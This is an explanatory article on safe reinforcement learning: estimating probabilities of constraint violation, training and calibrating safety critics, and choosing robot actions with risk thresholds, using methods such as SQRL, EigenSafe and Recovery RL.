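# Choosing actions from estimated probabilities of constraint violation in reinforcement learning

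## What is a constraint-violation probability, and what decision does it inform?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the learner, or agent, observes a state (a description of its current situation) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. A run is one sequence of states and actions from start to end, and its return is the total reward. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

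Nothing in this scheme marks an outcome as unacceptable, so safe reinforcement learning adds a safety signal, separate from the reward. The simplest is an indicator, which equals 1 at a step where the agent breaks a constraint (a robot falls, a car hits something) and 0 at every other step. The alternative is a cost, a number for each step such as wear on a joint, with a limit on the total for the run. A violation occurs when the agent breaks the constraint, whether by a single fall or by a total cost above the limit. The violation probability is the chance that this happens over a stated span, and an agent that can estimate it before acting can use it as well as the reward to choose an action.

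Suppose a delivery robot stands at the edge of a ravine and has three ways to the other side.

| Route | Average return | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 0.10 |
| Path | 7 | 0.04 |
| Detour | 4 | 0.01 |

A violation here is a fall, and the span is the whole run, from the choice of route to the end of the journey. The returns are averages over all runs, including those with a fall, and the reward includes no penalty for falling. An agent that maximises reward alone takes the bridge every time and falls in one run out of ten. It would still take the bridge if the violation probability were 0.5 and the average return stayed at 10, because its choice doesn't depend on the last column.

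### The span matters

For an action $a$ in a state $s$, with the policy $\pi$ choosing every later action, the violation probability over $n$ steps is

$$q_n^\pi(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{a violation within the next } n \text{ steps}\mid s,a).$$

When $n=1$, this is the risk of the next step alone, and when $n$ is the number of steps left, it is the risk of the rest of the run. The definition includes the policy because the same first step is safer when careful steps follow it.

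The value of $q$ for one action can vary widely depending on how many steps it covers. Suppose the bridge takes 21 steps. The first is onto a stone ramp, where the robot cannot fall, and the other 20 are on wet planks. On each plank, a robot still on its feet has a chance of about 0.00525 of slipping. For the action "step onto the ramp", the violation probability is 0 over one step, 0.05 over eleven steps and 0.10 over the whole run. An agent that looks only one step ahead would rate the bridge as safe at the start, and would detect a risk only when its next step was onto a plank.

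In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) call a state "potentially unsafe" if it looks safe now but every available action has some chance of eventually leading to an unsafe state. They find these states by working backwards from the set of unsafe states, repeatedly adding to it every state from which no action is sure to avoid it. The middle of the bridge is potentially unsafe, but the ramp is not, because the robot can still turn round there. Their own example is a car that has to slow down well before the danger arrives.

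Small risks also accumulate. A robot with an independent 0.001 chance of a violation at each step has a 0.63 chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the violation probability of a run is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which equals the expected number of violations. For this robot the sum is 1, well above the true probability of 0.63. If the first violation ends the run, as a fall from a bridge presumably would, there can be only one violation, so the expected number equals the violation probability. A designer who keeps the expected number of violations below 0.05 therefore also keeps the violation probability of the run below 0.05, though the robot may be more cautious than necessary.

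### Average cost and the chance of a violation

Write $C$ for the total cost of a run. There are two common ways to limit it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le b \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C>d)\le\delta.$$

The left inequality is an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average cost over a policy's runs. The right one is a chance constraint, which limits how often a run's cost exceeds $d$.

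Suppose the cost limit $d$ is 5. A steady policy costs 2 in every run, while an erratic policy costs 0 in 90% of runs and 20 in the other 10%. Both average 2, so an expected-cost constraint with $b=2$ accepts both. But the steady policy never exceeds the limit, while the erratic one exceeds it in 10% of runs, so a chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$ would reject it. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of 2 does limit the violation rate, but only to below 40%.

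*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simpler example, in which the two policies can also earn the same reward. At each step the agent can go left, which adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. Under a rule that damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has 5 units of damage. Under a rule that damage must average at most 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage also averages 5, but a sixth of its runs have none and a third have more than 5.

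Many methods limit the average cost rather than the probability of violation, mostly because this is easier. The expected cost of a run is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, so the problem becomes a linear program when the transition probabilities are known, as Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. A chance constraint depends on the run as a whole, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally nonconvex. Lu and Yi call it the stronger requirement, which can be true for rare high-cost runs but is not always. For example, a policy with zero cost in 96% of runs and a cost of 1,000 in the other 4% satisfies a chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$, even though its average cost is 40. Despite the difficulty, chance constraints have been used in robotics. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*,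 Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended a training method from expected-cost constraints to a wider class that includes a cap on the probability of a collision during a run, and used it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone.

A chance constraint also allows the agent to violate the constraint with probability up to $\delta$, but puts no condition on how the agent uses that allowance. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that steer into violations because violating runs have a low cost, the quantity the controller minimises. In one simulated environment, a standard controller's violating runs had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its safe runs. The paper proposes counting performance only in runs that satisfy the constraint. This raised the cost of violating runs to 6.85 and barely changed the cost of safe runs, which was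 16.23.

### Chance in the environment and lack of knowledge

The bridge's estimate of 0.10 could rest on very different evidence. If the robot has fallen in 1,000 of 10,000 crossings, the planks are slippery and more crossings will not change the estimate much. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and is called aleatoric uncertainty. If the robot has fallen once in ten crossings, the estimate is again 0.10, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from below 0.01 to about 0.45. Most of the uncertainty is now epistemic, which means that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) borrows the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or quite unsure of an estimate of 20%.

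The difference between epistemic uncertainty and chance in the environment may not matter for a single forced decision, as the same work notes, because the agent has to act on the number it has. It starts to matter once the agent has other options. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to gather information or restrict operation, whereas chance can require robust control even after more data has come in. Our robot could send a test weight across the bridge, which would help in the ten-crossings case but waste time in the other.

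Epistemic uncertainty is not itself a measure of danger, because a dangerous obstacle such as a wall can be entirely predictable. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) tested the relationship with a simulated robot, comparing the disagreement among several learned models of the robot's surroundings with the true distance to the nearest obstacle. The correlation between uncertainty and collision risk was below 0.15. It was 0.04 in open space and negative in the conditions that produced the collisions, meaning that the models' predictions differed less where the danger was greater.

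### Why not put a penalty in the reward?

Instead of estimating the violation probability separately, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall and have the robot maximise the result. With a penalty of 60, the bridge is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the path 7 − 2.4 = 4.6 and the detour 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so the robot takes the path. If the return from the bridge rises to 12, the robot takes the bridge under the same penalty, whereas a rule against any violation probability above 0.05 would still keep it on the path. OpenAI made the same argument about a self-driving car when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments. If the penalty per collision is fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the best policy, so OpenAI considered it better to fix an acceptable collision rate and let training adjust the penalty. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking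 Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a designer cannot check before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and under too severe a penalty the agent may learn nothing.

Fixed penalties nevertheless remained common in deep learning. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against using them for non-negotiable requirements, though they accept them for soft preferences. One reason is that finding the right penalty can take repeated training runs. In one example, which concerned network size rather than safety, the search took seven runs, while a constrained method needed one. Their point about accountability seems more important for safety. Lowering a penalty relaxes a requirement, as raising a stated limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning, while a change to the limit is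 a visible decision.

Constraints also pose a theoretical difficulty for Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the implicit requirements under which the hypothesis is true. Suppose the robot's violation rate may average at most 0.07. Its best policy is then to toss a coin between the bridge and the path, which gives a violation rate of exactly 0.07 and a return of 8.5. No fine can make the coin toss the only best policy, because a problem with one reward always has a best policy that does not randomise, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. A fine can at most make the bridge and the path tie.

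That result assumes that the states and actions stay the same. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises only the runs that go over the limit. It proves that a large enough penalty then yields a policy that satisfies the expected-cost constraint.

A designer who uses a separate safety signal must still specify what counts as a violation. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that it only moves this problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that a cost function can be learned from human feedback as well as a reward function can. They also conjecture that cost functions will transfer between tasks more easily than reward functions, since "do not strike a person" applies whatever the robot is building.

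### Rules that could pick another route

The simplest rule sets a risk threshold, the highest violation probability at which an action is still allowed. A threshold of 0.05 rules out the bridge, so the robot takes the path, the better of the two remaining routes. Other rules multiply each route's violation probability by a risk weight and subtract the result from its return. The risk weight is the amount of reward the agent will give up per unit of probability, and a large enough weight makes the path, or even the detour, score highest. A limit can instead apply to the risk of a whole run, so that a robot with several ravines to cross can take one bridge and offset its risk with detours elsewhere. Still other rules measure the worst outcomes. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost that runs exceed with no more than a stated probability, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over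 a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

The strictest requirement is that a violation must never happen, and both Wachi et al. and Jiang et al. list it. In this example it rules out all three routes, so the robot needs a fallback for when no action meets the requirement.

Most of these rules need the values in the last column of the table, or something close to them, and a real robot has to estimate them. It often uses a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of a future violation after a given action in a given state.

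## How does an agent estimate the probability of a violation?

When an agent knows its transition probabilities, it can calculate the violation probability exactly. Suppose a robot is walking along a ledge, where it is either in the middle or at the edge, and falling violates the constraint. From the middle, each step keeps it in the middle with probability 0.9 and takes it to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the middle with probability 0.5, stays at the edge with probability 0.3 and falls with probability 0.2. Over one step, the violation probability is 0 from the middle and 0.2 from the edge. Over two steps, it is the probability of falling on the first step plus the one-step violation probabilities of the places the robot may move to, each weighted by the probability of moving there. That gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 from the middle and 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26 from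 the edge. Repeating the calculation for three steps gives 0.044 from the middle and 0.288 from the edge.

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies this method, dynamic programming, to a robot on a small grid. At each step the robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays put or slips to one of the other neighbouring cells. The calculation needs every transition probability and a separate entry for every state. Nobody has either for a walking robot with a dozen joints and a camera, so it has to learn its estimates from experience.

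### The safety critic's recursion

A safety critic uses the same step-by-step reasoning without a known model. Let $I(s)$ equal 1 if the state $s$ breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the first violation ends the run. If $s$ breaks the constraint, the violation has already happened, so $Q(s,a)=1$. If not, any violation must come later, and its probability now is the average of its probability at the next step, over the next states $s'$ that may follow and the actions $a'$ that the policy may then choose. Both cases fit into one equation, to which most methods add a discount factor $\gamma$:

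$$Q^\pi(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

If $\gamma=1$ and $Q$ is set to 0 when a run ends safely, $Q$ equals the probability of a violation during the rest of the run.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to satisfy this equation. Its tasks include keeping a simulated four-legged robot from falling and keeping a robot hand from dropping a cube.

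1. The robot acts in a setting where violations do little harm, such as a simulator, and stores each state, action and next state, with a label for any violation.
2. For a stored transition, the policy chooses an action $a'$ in the next state $s'$.
3. The program computes a target, which is 1 if $s$ breaks the constraint and otherwise $\gamma$ times the estimate for $s'$ and $a'$. That estimate comes from an older copy of the network, known as the target network, because a target that shifted with every update would make training unstable.
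4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for $s$ and $a$ and the target.
5. It repeats this for many transitions, and brings the older copy up to date from time to time.

Suppose the critic gives 0.10 for a step on the bridge, and the older copy gives 0.20 for the step after it. With $\gamma=0.99$ the target is 0.198, so the update raises the critic's estimate. The next time the robot reaches the same plank, it may keep its balance, and then the target will be lower. The mean of these targets minimizes the average squared error, which is why training with a squared error leads to a probability. The first updates after a fall change the estimate only for the last step or so before it, and later updates carry the change to earlier steps.

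### What discounting does to the number

A critic with discount factor $\gamma$ gives the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps until the violation, and a run without a violation counts as 0. If a violation is certain to happen ten steps from now, the critic gives $0.9^{10}=0.35$ with $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.90 with $\gamma=0.99$. If it is certain to happen a hundred steps from now, the critic gives 0.37 with $\gamma=0.99$.

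The choice of discount factor can change the agent's decision. If the delivery robot takes the bridge, its probability of a violation is 0.10 over 21 steps. For the action "step onto the ramp", a perfectly trained critic gives 0.089 with $\gamma=0.99$ but 0.036 with $\gamma=0.9$. If the robot rejects any action with an estimate above 0.05, it would avoid the bridge with $\gamma=0.99$ and cross it with $\gamma=0.9$.

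The critic's discounted value is still a probability. If the run had a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping harmlessly at each step, the value would be the chance that a violation comes before the stop. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, use this interpretation to train an estimator without the recursion. They draw a random number of steps from the distribution of stopping times (100 on average at their $\gamma$ of 0.99), check whether the robot was still going after that many steps, and train a network to predict the result. The only label they need is whether a run ended in failure. If the draw goes past the end of a recording that a time limit cut short, they count the robot as having survived. This makes states near the end look slightly too safe, but it probably matters little with a limit of 1,000 steps.

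There are still good reasons to discount. Srinivasan and colleagues do it to limit how far back a failure signal spreads, and Jang and colleagues note that a discount below 1 gives the recursion a single solution. Discounting also keeps the estimates useful in runs with no fixed end. On the ledge, the chance of a fall within 100 steps is 0.92 from the middle and 0.94 from the edge, and both approach 1 as the run gets longer. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted values are 0.16 and 0.35, which at least show that the middle is safer.

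Mestres and colleagues showed that under their discounted constraint, a run's true violation probability can exceed the limit $\delta$ by at most an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This excess is zero when $\gamma=1$. They also give a stricter constraint that keeps the probability within $\delta$. For a run of 100 states with $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it cuts the allowance per state from 0.0005 to about 0.0003.

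### Which policy acts afterwards?

A robot on the ramp has a violation probability of 0 if its policy always turns back, 0.10 if it always goes on, and 0.05 if it picks either with equal probability. The critic's estimate therefore depends on which policy chooses $a'$ in step 2, and the policy keeps changing during training.

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on a small, separate store of runs from the latest version of the policy. They expected that training it on all the robot's past experience would make it too pessimistic, because the early experience comes from a nearly random policy, and a cautious step can look dangerous merely because reckless steps followed it. Their method assumes that the robot will keep avoiding actions that the critic rates as too risky. This makes the definition of risk circular, since the critic restricts the policy and the policy determines the correct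 risk estimates, so they update the two in turn. During this phase they also pick actions with estimated risks just below the limit, where a mistake in the critic would matter most.

The estimated risk can be too high or too low. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) starts from recorded data that consist largely of violations, so its critic overstates the risk at first. Luo and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the overestimate prevents violations early on and fades as the robot collects experience with its own policy. Jang and colleagues warn that their method may overestimate safety in some areas until the policy has settled. A critic that learns from a fixed set of recordings, using the recorded next action as $a'$, estimates the risk under the policy that made the recordings. If a skilled human operated the robot, the estimated risk is that of the same human continuing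 to operate it.

### How many violations does it take?

If a violation has probability $p$ per run, the probability of seeing none in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.01$ and $N=300$, this is 0.049. So if a robot completes 300 runs without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that its violation probability is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million. The runs must all use the same policy in the same conditions, so strictly speaking, updating the policy restarts the count.

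That applies to a single number, the violation probability of a whole run, but a critic needs estimates for individual states and actions. Xiong and colleagues use the same formula to work out which next states an agent can expect to have seen after trying an action $N$ times. In a problem with $S$ states, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent has seen every next state whose probability is at least $\log(S/\delta)/N$. With 1,000 states, 1,000 tries and $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee covers only next states with a probability above about 1%. The agent may never have seen a rarer next state, which could be the bottom of the ravine.

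An agent has to see many violations to learn how to avoid them, but each one it causes is itself a safety failure, as Luo and colleagues point out. The usual solution is to get examples of violations from elsewhere. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest simulation, slow-moving robots, human supervision and records of car accidents. Luo and colleagues use recordings from similar robots with different dynamics, then adapt the critic with a set of recordings from the new robot that is 10 to 100 times smaller. In simulation, this cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods. Jang and colleagues recorded 203 failed attempts at a kitchen task alongside 150 successful ones.

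Even if training starts with enough violations, they become rare as the policy improves, and the stored experience fills up with safe steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) argue that a critic trained on this experience forgets the kinds of failure it learned earlier. They keep separate replay buffers (stores of past experience) for safe and unsafe examples, and draw 20% of each training batch from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one.

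Overrepresenting unsafe examples in training helps the critic recognise danger, but it distorts the probabilities. If 1% of the robot's real experience is unsafe but 80% of the training examples are, the critic learns odds that are 396 times too high. A state with a true violation probability of 0.001 then gets an estimate of 0.28, and one with 0.01 gets 0.80. The order of the states stays the same, so the critic can still pick the safer of two actions, but a limit of 0.05 on its estimates no longer corresponds to a true probability of 5%. A designer who knows both proportions can divide the odds by 396. Alternatively, the designer can correct the estimates after training, using data with the natural proportions.

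### Predicting over a fixed number of steps

Ju and colleagues train a critic, without the recursion, to estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps. The labels come directly from recorded runs. A step is labelled unsafe if the run ends in a fall within $H$ steps, and safe otherwise. The network learns these labels by ordinary classification, with less weight on falls that are further off and extra terms that keep its output smooth. The designer chooses $H$, and the estimate has no discount.

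The robot coped best with pushes and uneven ground when the span was $H=25$, or half a second. A shorter span gave too little warning. At $H=50$, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious in conditions not seen in training, so the robot often did worse.

Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with a version of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. This version labels the first two-thirds of a run as safe and only the last tenth of a second as unsafe. Their critic detected falls an average of 30 steps ahead on flat ground, compared with 12 for SafeFall, and 25 steps ahead on uneven ground, compared with 17. On flat ground, it missed fewer falls than SafeFall (8% against 17%) but raised false alarms in more of the safe cases (7% against 2%). These error rates are hard to reconcile with the accuracy in the same table, which is only about 62% for both predictors, so the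 warning times seem the more useful result. Part of the difference may also come from the new critic combining five networks and giving more weight to the most pessimistic.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, make fixed-horizon safety predictions from camera images alone. One of their designs maps recent images directly to a probability of safety. Another first forecasts future images, then classifies them as safe or unsafe, and this worked better over long horizons. Forecast errors build up, though, until the forecast images look unlike those the classifier was trained on. The method therefore adjusts the classifier as it runs, so that it gives consistent outputs for slightly altered versions of the same image.

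### EigenSafe's long-run estimate

Jang and colleagues object that most earlier safety critics learn a proxy for safety, such as a margin or a barrier score, that doesn't correspond to a probability. Such a score can be inconsistent between states, or so cautious that the robot gives up reward without becoming safer. Jang and colleagues also object to discounting, because it can undermine the guarantees a method claims.

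Their alternative starts from a regularity in the exact calculation. On the ledge, the chance of still being up after three steps is 0.956 from the middle and 0.712 from the edge, and after four steps it is 0.932 and 0.692. Each extra step now multiplies both numbers by about 0.974, and the edge stays at about 0.74 times the middle. This pattern holds for as long as the robot keeps walking. In general, after many steps,

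$$\Pr(\text{no violation in } t \text{ steps}\mid s,a)\approx c\,\psi(s,a)\,\lambda^t.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the same for all states and measures the policy's overall safety, $\psi$ compares one state-action pair with another, and $c$ is a constant. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the one-step calculation and $\psi$ is the corresponding eigenfunction, hence the name.

EigenSafe learns $\psi$ and $\lambda$ together by adjusting a network for $\psi$ and a single number for $\lambda$ until the average of $\psi$ at the next step equals $\lambda$ times $\psi$ now. It sets $\psi$ to zero after a violation. The equation needs no discount, but $\psi=0$ everywhere would solve it, so EigenSafe scales $\psi$ to make its highest value 1.

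In four simulated tasks, EigenSafe gave a better balance of reward and survival than two earlier safe-learning methods and a learner with no safety constraint. In the kitchen task, a robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. The score $\psi$ dropped when the arm had a poor grip, before any almonds fell. Choosing among 50 candidate actions by this score made the arm safer than training it only on successful demonstrations, though each setting had only 20 trials. Choosing the tenth-ranked action worked best, because the top-ranked action was more likely to be unlike anything in the data, and the score is unreliable for such actions.

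EigenSafe's $\psi$ gives the ratio between two states' chances of staying safe, but it isn't itself a violation probability. On the ledge, $\psi$ is 1 in the middle and 0.74 at the edge, and the chances of lasting 100 steps, 0.076 and 0.056, are in about the same ratio. To get a violation probability, a designer also needs $c$ and $\lambda^t$. The theory assumes that the robot can get from any safe state to any other, which suits a robot that walks around indefinitely better than one that crosses a bridge once.

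### Checking the estimates

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a critic is well calibrated, a violation follows in about 5% of the cases where it gives 0.05. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ estimates into bins, compares the average estimate $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the observed rate of violations $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases $n_b$:

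$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\big|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score, but the Brier score also depends on how well the estimates separate dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose the delivery robot takes the bridge, the path and the detour equally often, with violation probabilities of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. A critic that always estimates 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, since the overall violation rate is 0.05, but it doesn't help the robot choose a route. Its Brier score is 0.0475, only slightly worse than the 0.0461 of a critic that gives the exact probability for each route. When violations are rare, even a constant guess can get a low Brier score,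 so a critic's score needs to be compared with that of a constant guess.

In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) proved that, at every point in a run, the estimate with the best expected Brier score is the policy's value function, which the undiscounted recursion computes. They then tested two ways of training a predictor of whether a robot would complete its task. One matched each step's estimate to the final outcome, and the other matched it to the next step's estimate, as the recursion does. On tasks the predictor had not seen, the recursion gave a lower Brier score in 15 of 17 comparisons, and the largest drop was from 0.344 to 0.192.

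A predictor with a better Brier score did not always give better warnings. For the simplest type of network in the same experiments, the recursion improved the Brier score in five of six comparisons but made the ranking of failed and successful runs worse in all six. On one real robot arm, the chance that the predictor ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one fell from 59% to 51%, where random guessing would give 50%.

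Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, found the reverse case, where calibration improved but the ranking barely changed. They trained a network to estimate the collision risk of a simulated robot arm's candidate actions, with and without a training term that penalises poor calibration. The term reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.04, but raised the chance of ranking a collision above a safe case only from 87% to 88%. Without the term, the network's estimates could have been used to choose the less risky action, but not to judge whether a risk was above 5%.

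Recalibration adjusts a critic's estimates after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output by a constant, chosen on separate data, before converting it to a probability. This moderates overconfident estimates without changing their order. In one of Zhong and colleagues' training runs, it lowered the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052 and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079. Collisions made up 11.4% of the cases, so always predicting 11.4% would have given a Brier score of 0.101, only slightly worse than the network's score before recalibration. Mao and colleagues, who balance safe and unsafe examples in training, try seven recalibration methods on separate data and keep the one with the lowest ECE.

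Recalibration cannot add information that the critic lacks. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), an earlier version of Mao and colleagues' work, measured the effect of recalibration on a cart balancing a pole. For one predictor, recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.033 to 0.029 for predictions 20 steps ahead, and from 0.269 to 0.195 for predictions 200 steps ahead. Always predicting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than the 200-step predictions scored before recalibration.

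Most of these tests involve frequent failures, and checking a critic is much harder where violations are rare. If a critic estimates a probability of 0.01 for each of 1,000 test cases and ten end in violations, the observed rate matches the estimate, but the data are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A correction fitted to one policy also may not hold for the next.

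Some designers instead fit the limit to the critic's scores. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots on manipulation tasks, sets the highest acceptable risk score for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The limits were 0.44 for plucking a block, 0.61 for moving a nut and 0.65 for plugging in a USB connector. If these scores were read as probabilities, the last two limits would allow actions that are more likely than not to fail. The limits serve only as cut-offs on a score, and setting one for a new task requires failed runs of that task.

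## How does an agent choose by a risk threshold?

The agent removes every action whose estimated probability of violating a constraint is above the risk threshold, then uses its ordinary policy to choose among the rest. The rule that removes the actions is called a mask.

With a threshold of 0.05, the delivery robot can't take the bridge, so it takes the path. At 0.02, it can take only the detour, and its average return drops from 7 to 4. At 0.2, all three routes meet the threshold, and the robot takes the bridge, as it would without a threshold. At 0.005, no route meets the threshold, and the robot needs a fallback.

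A policy that chooses at random needs one more step. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability for action $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's risk estimate and $\epsilon$ is the threshold, the masked policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)/Z(s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the total probability of the actions that pass, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot takes the bridge, the path and the detour with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 rules out the bridge, so $Z=0.3$ and the robot takes the path with probability 2/3 and the detour with probability 1/3.

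### SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues built this rule into a method called SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task and learns a policy and a safety critic together. It then learns the real task during fine-tuning, with the critic masking its actions from the start. For example, a simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then at 0.4.

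A robot like this cannot list its actions, because each motor command can take any value within a range. SQRL therefore works with a sample of actions at each step:

1. It draws a number of candidate actions from the policy.
2. It computes the critic's estimate for each candidate and discards those above the threshold.
3. It picks one of the remaining candidates at random, favouring those to which the policy gives a high probability.
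4. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

Choosing uniformly among the candidates in step 3 would already reproduce the masked policy, since more probable actions appear more often among them. The extra weighting makes those actions even more likely to be chosen.

In the experiments, the fallback in step 4 typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the run. Sampling can also trigger the fallback when safe actions exist. If 2% of the actions the policy proposes would pass, a sample of 100 will contain none of them 13% of the time. SQRL makes this less likely by penalising the policy during fine-tuning for proposing risky actions.

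### SQRL's safety theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues give a theorem that covers the learning process as well as the final policy. Under four assumptions, every policy that the robot uses during fine-tuning has a discounted violation probability of at most the threshold. The assumptions are:

1. The critic gives the true discounted violation probability for every state and action that the robot has experienced.
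2. If an action can lead directly to an unsafe state, it does so with a probability above the threshold.
3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning.
4. In every safe state, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another safe state.

The proof is by contradiction. A policy's violation probability is an average over the actions it takes. If that average exceeded the threshold, at least one of those actions would have a risk above it, but the mask has removed all such actions.

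The paper makes these assumptions only for its analysis. The first assumption cannot hold exactly for a neural network trained on limited data, and SQRL also departs from it on purpose. The theorem requires the risk under the masked policy, but the training targets use actions from the unmasked policy, because early in training the critic was so pessimistic that the mask would have rejected most safe actions.

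The second assumption fails on the ravine bridge, where each plank has a 0.00525 chance of a fall, far below a threshold of 0.05. When the assumption does hold, the theorem is not very informative. Ignoring the discount, the mask then removes every action that could cause a violation at the next step, so the robot never has one. The theorem therefore suits dangers concentrated in a single step better than small risks that build up over many steps.

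The third assumption is doubtful whenever the real task differs from the practice task. In one experiment, the robot's feet had 25% more friction in fine-tuning than in pre-training. This changes the true probabilities, so even a critic that was exact in pre-training would be somewhat wrong. The fourth assumption is easy to satisfy but too weak. An action with a 90% chance of a fall satisfies it, because the other 10% leads to a safe state. The proof needs every safe state to have an action with risk below the threshold, and SQRL has a fallback because sometimes no such action exists.

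### SQRL's failure rates

The experiments used three simulated environments. In the first, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round, and with SQRL it fell 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot using SQRL fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, and a learner without a safety critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the learner without a critic was better at turning it.

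These rates are good, but they don't show that the threshold worked as a limit on probability. SQRL's default threshold was 0.1 and its default discount factor was 0.7. With that discount, a fall certain to happen seven steps from now has a value of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which is below the threshold, so the mask allows the action. The four-legged robot's runs lasted up to 500 steps.

### Recovery RL

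SQRL's fallback chooses only among actions that the ordinary policy proposed. If that policy is driving a robot fast toward a wall, the safest candidate may be only slightly slower. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead takes the fallback action from a second policy, trained only to lower the critic's risk estimate, while the task policy is trained only to earn reward. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if its estimated risk is within the threshold. Otherwise the robot carries out the recovery policy's action.

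The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings that include violations, and both keep learning during the task. Suppose the task policy proposes a step onto the bridge, and the recovery policy steps back instead. If the robot stored only the step back, the task policy would never learn that proposing the bridge leads to a step back. The method therefore trains the task policy on the action it proposed, paired with what happened. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

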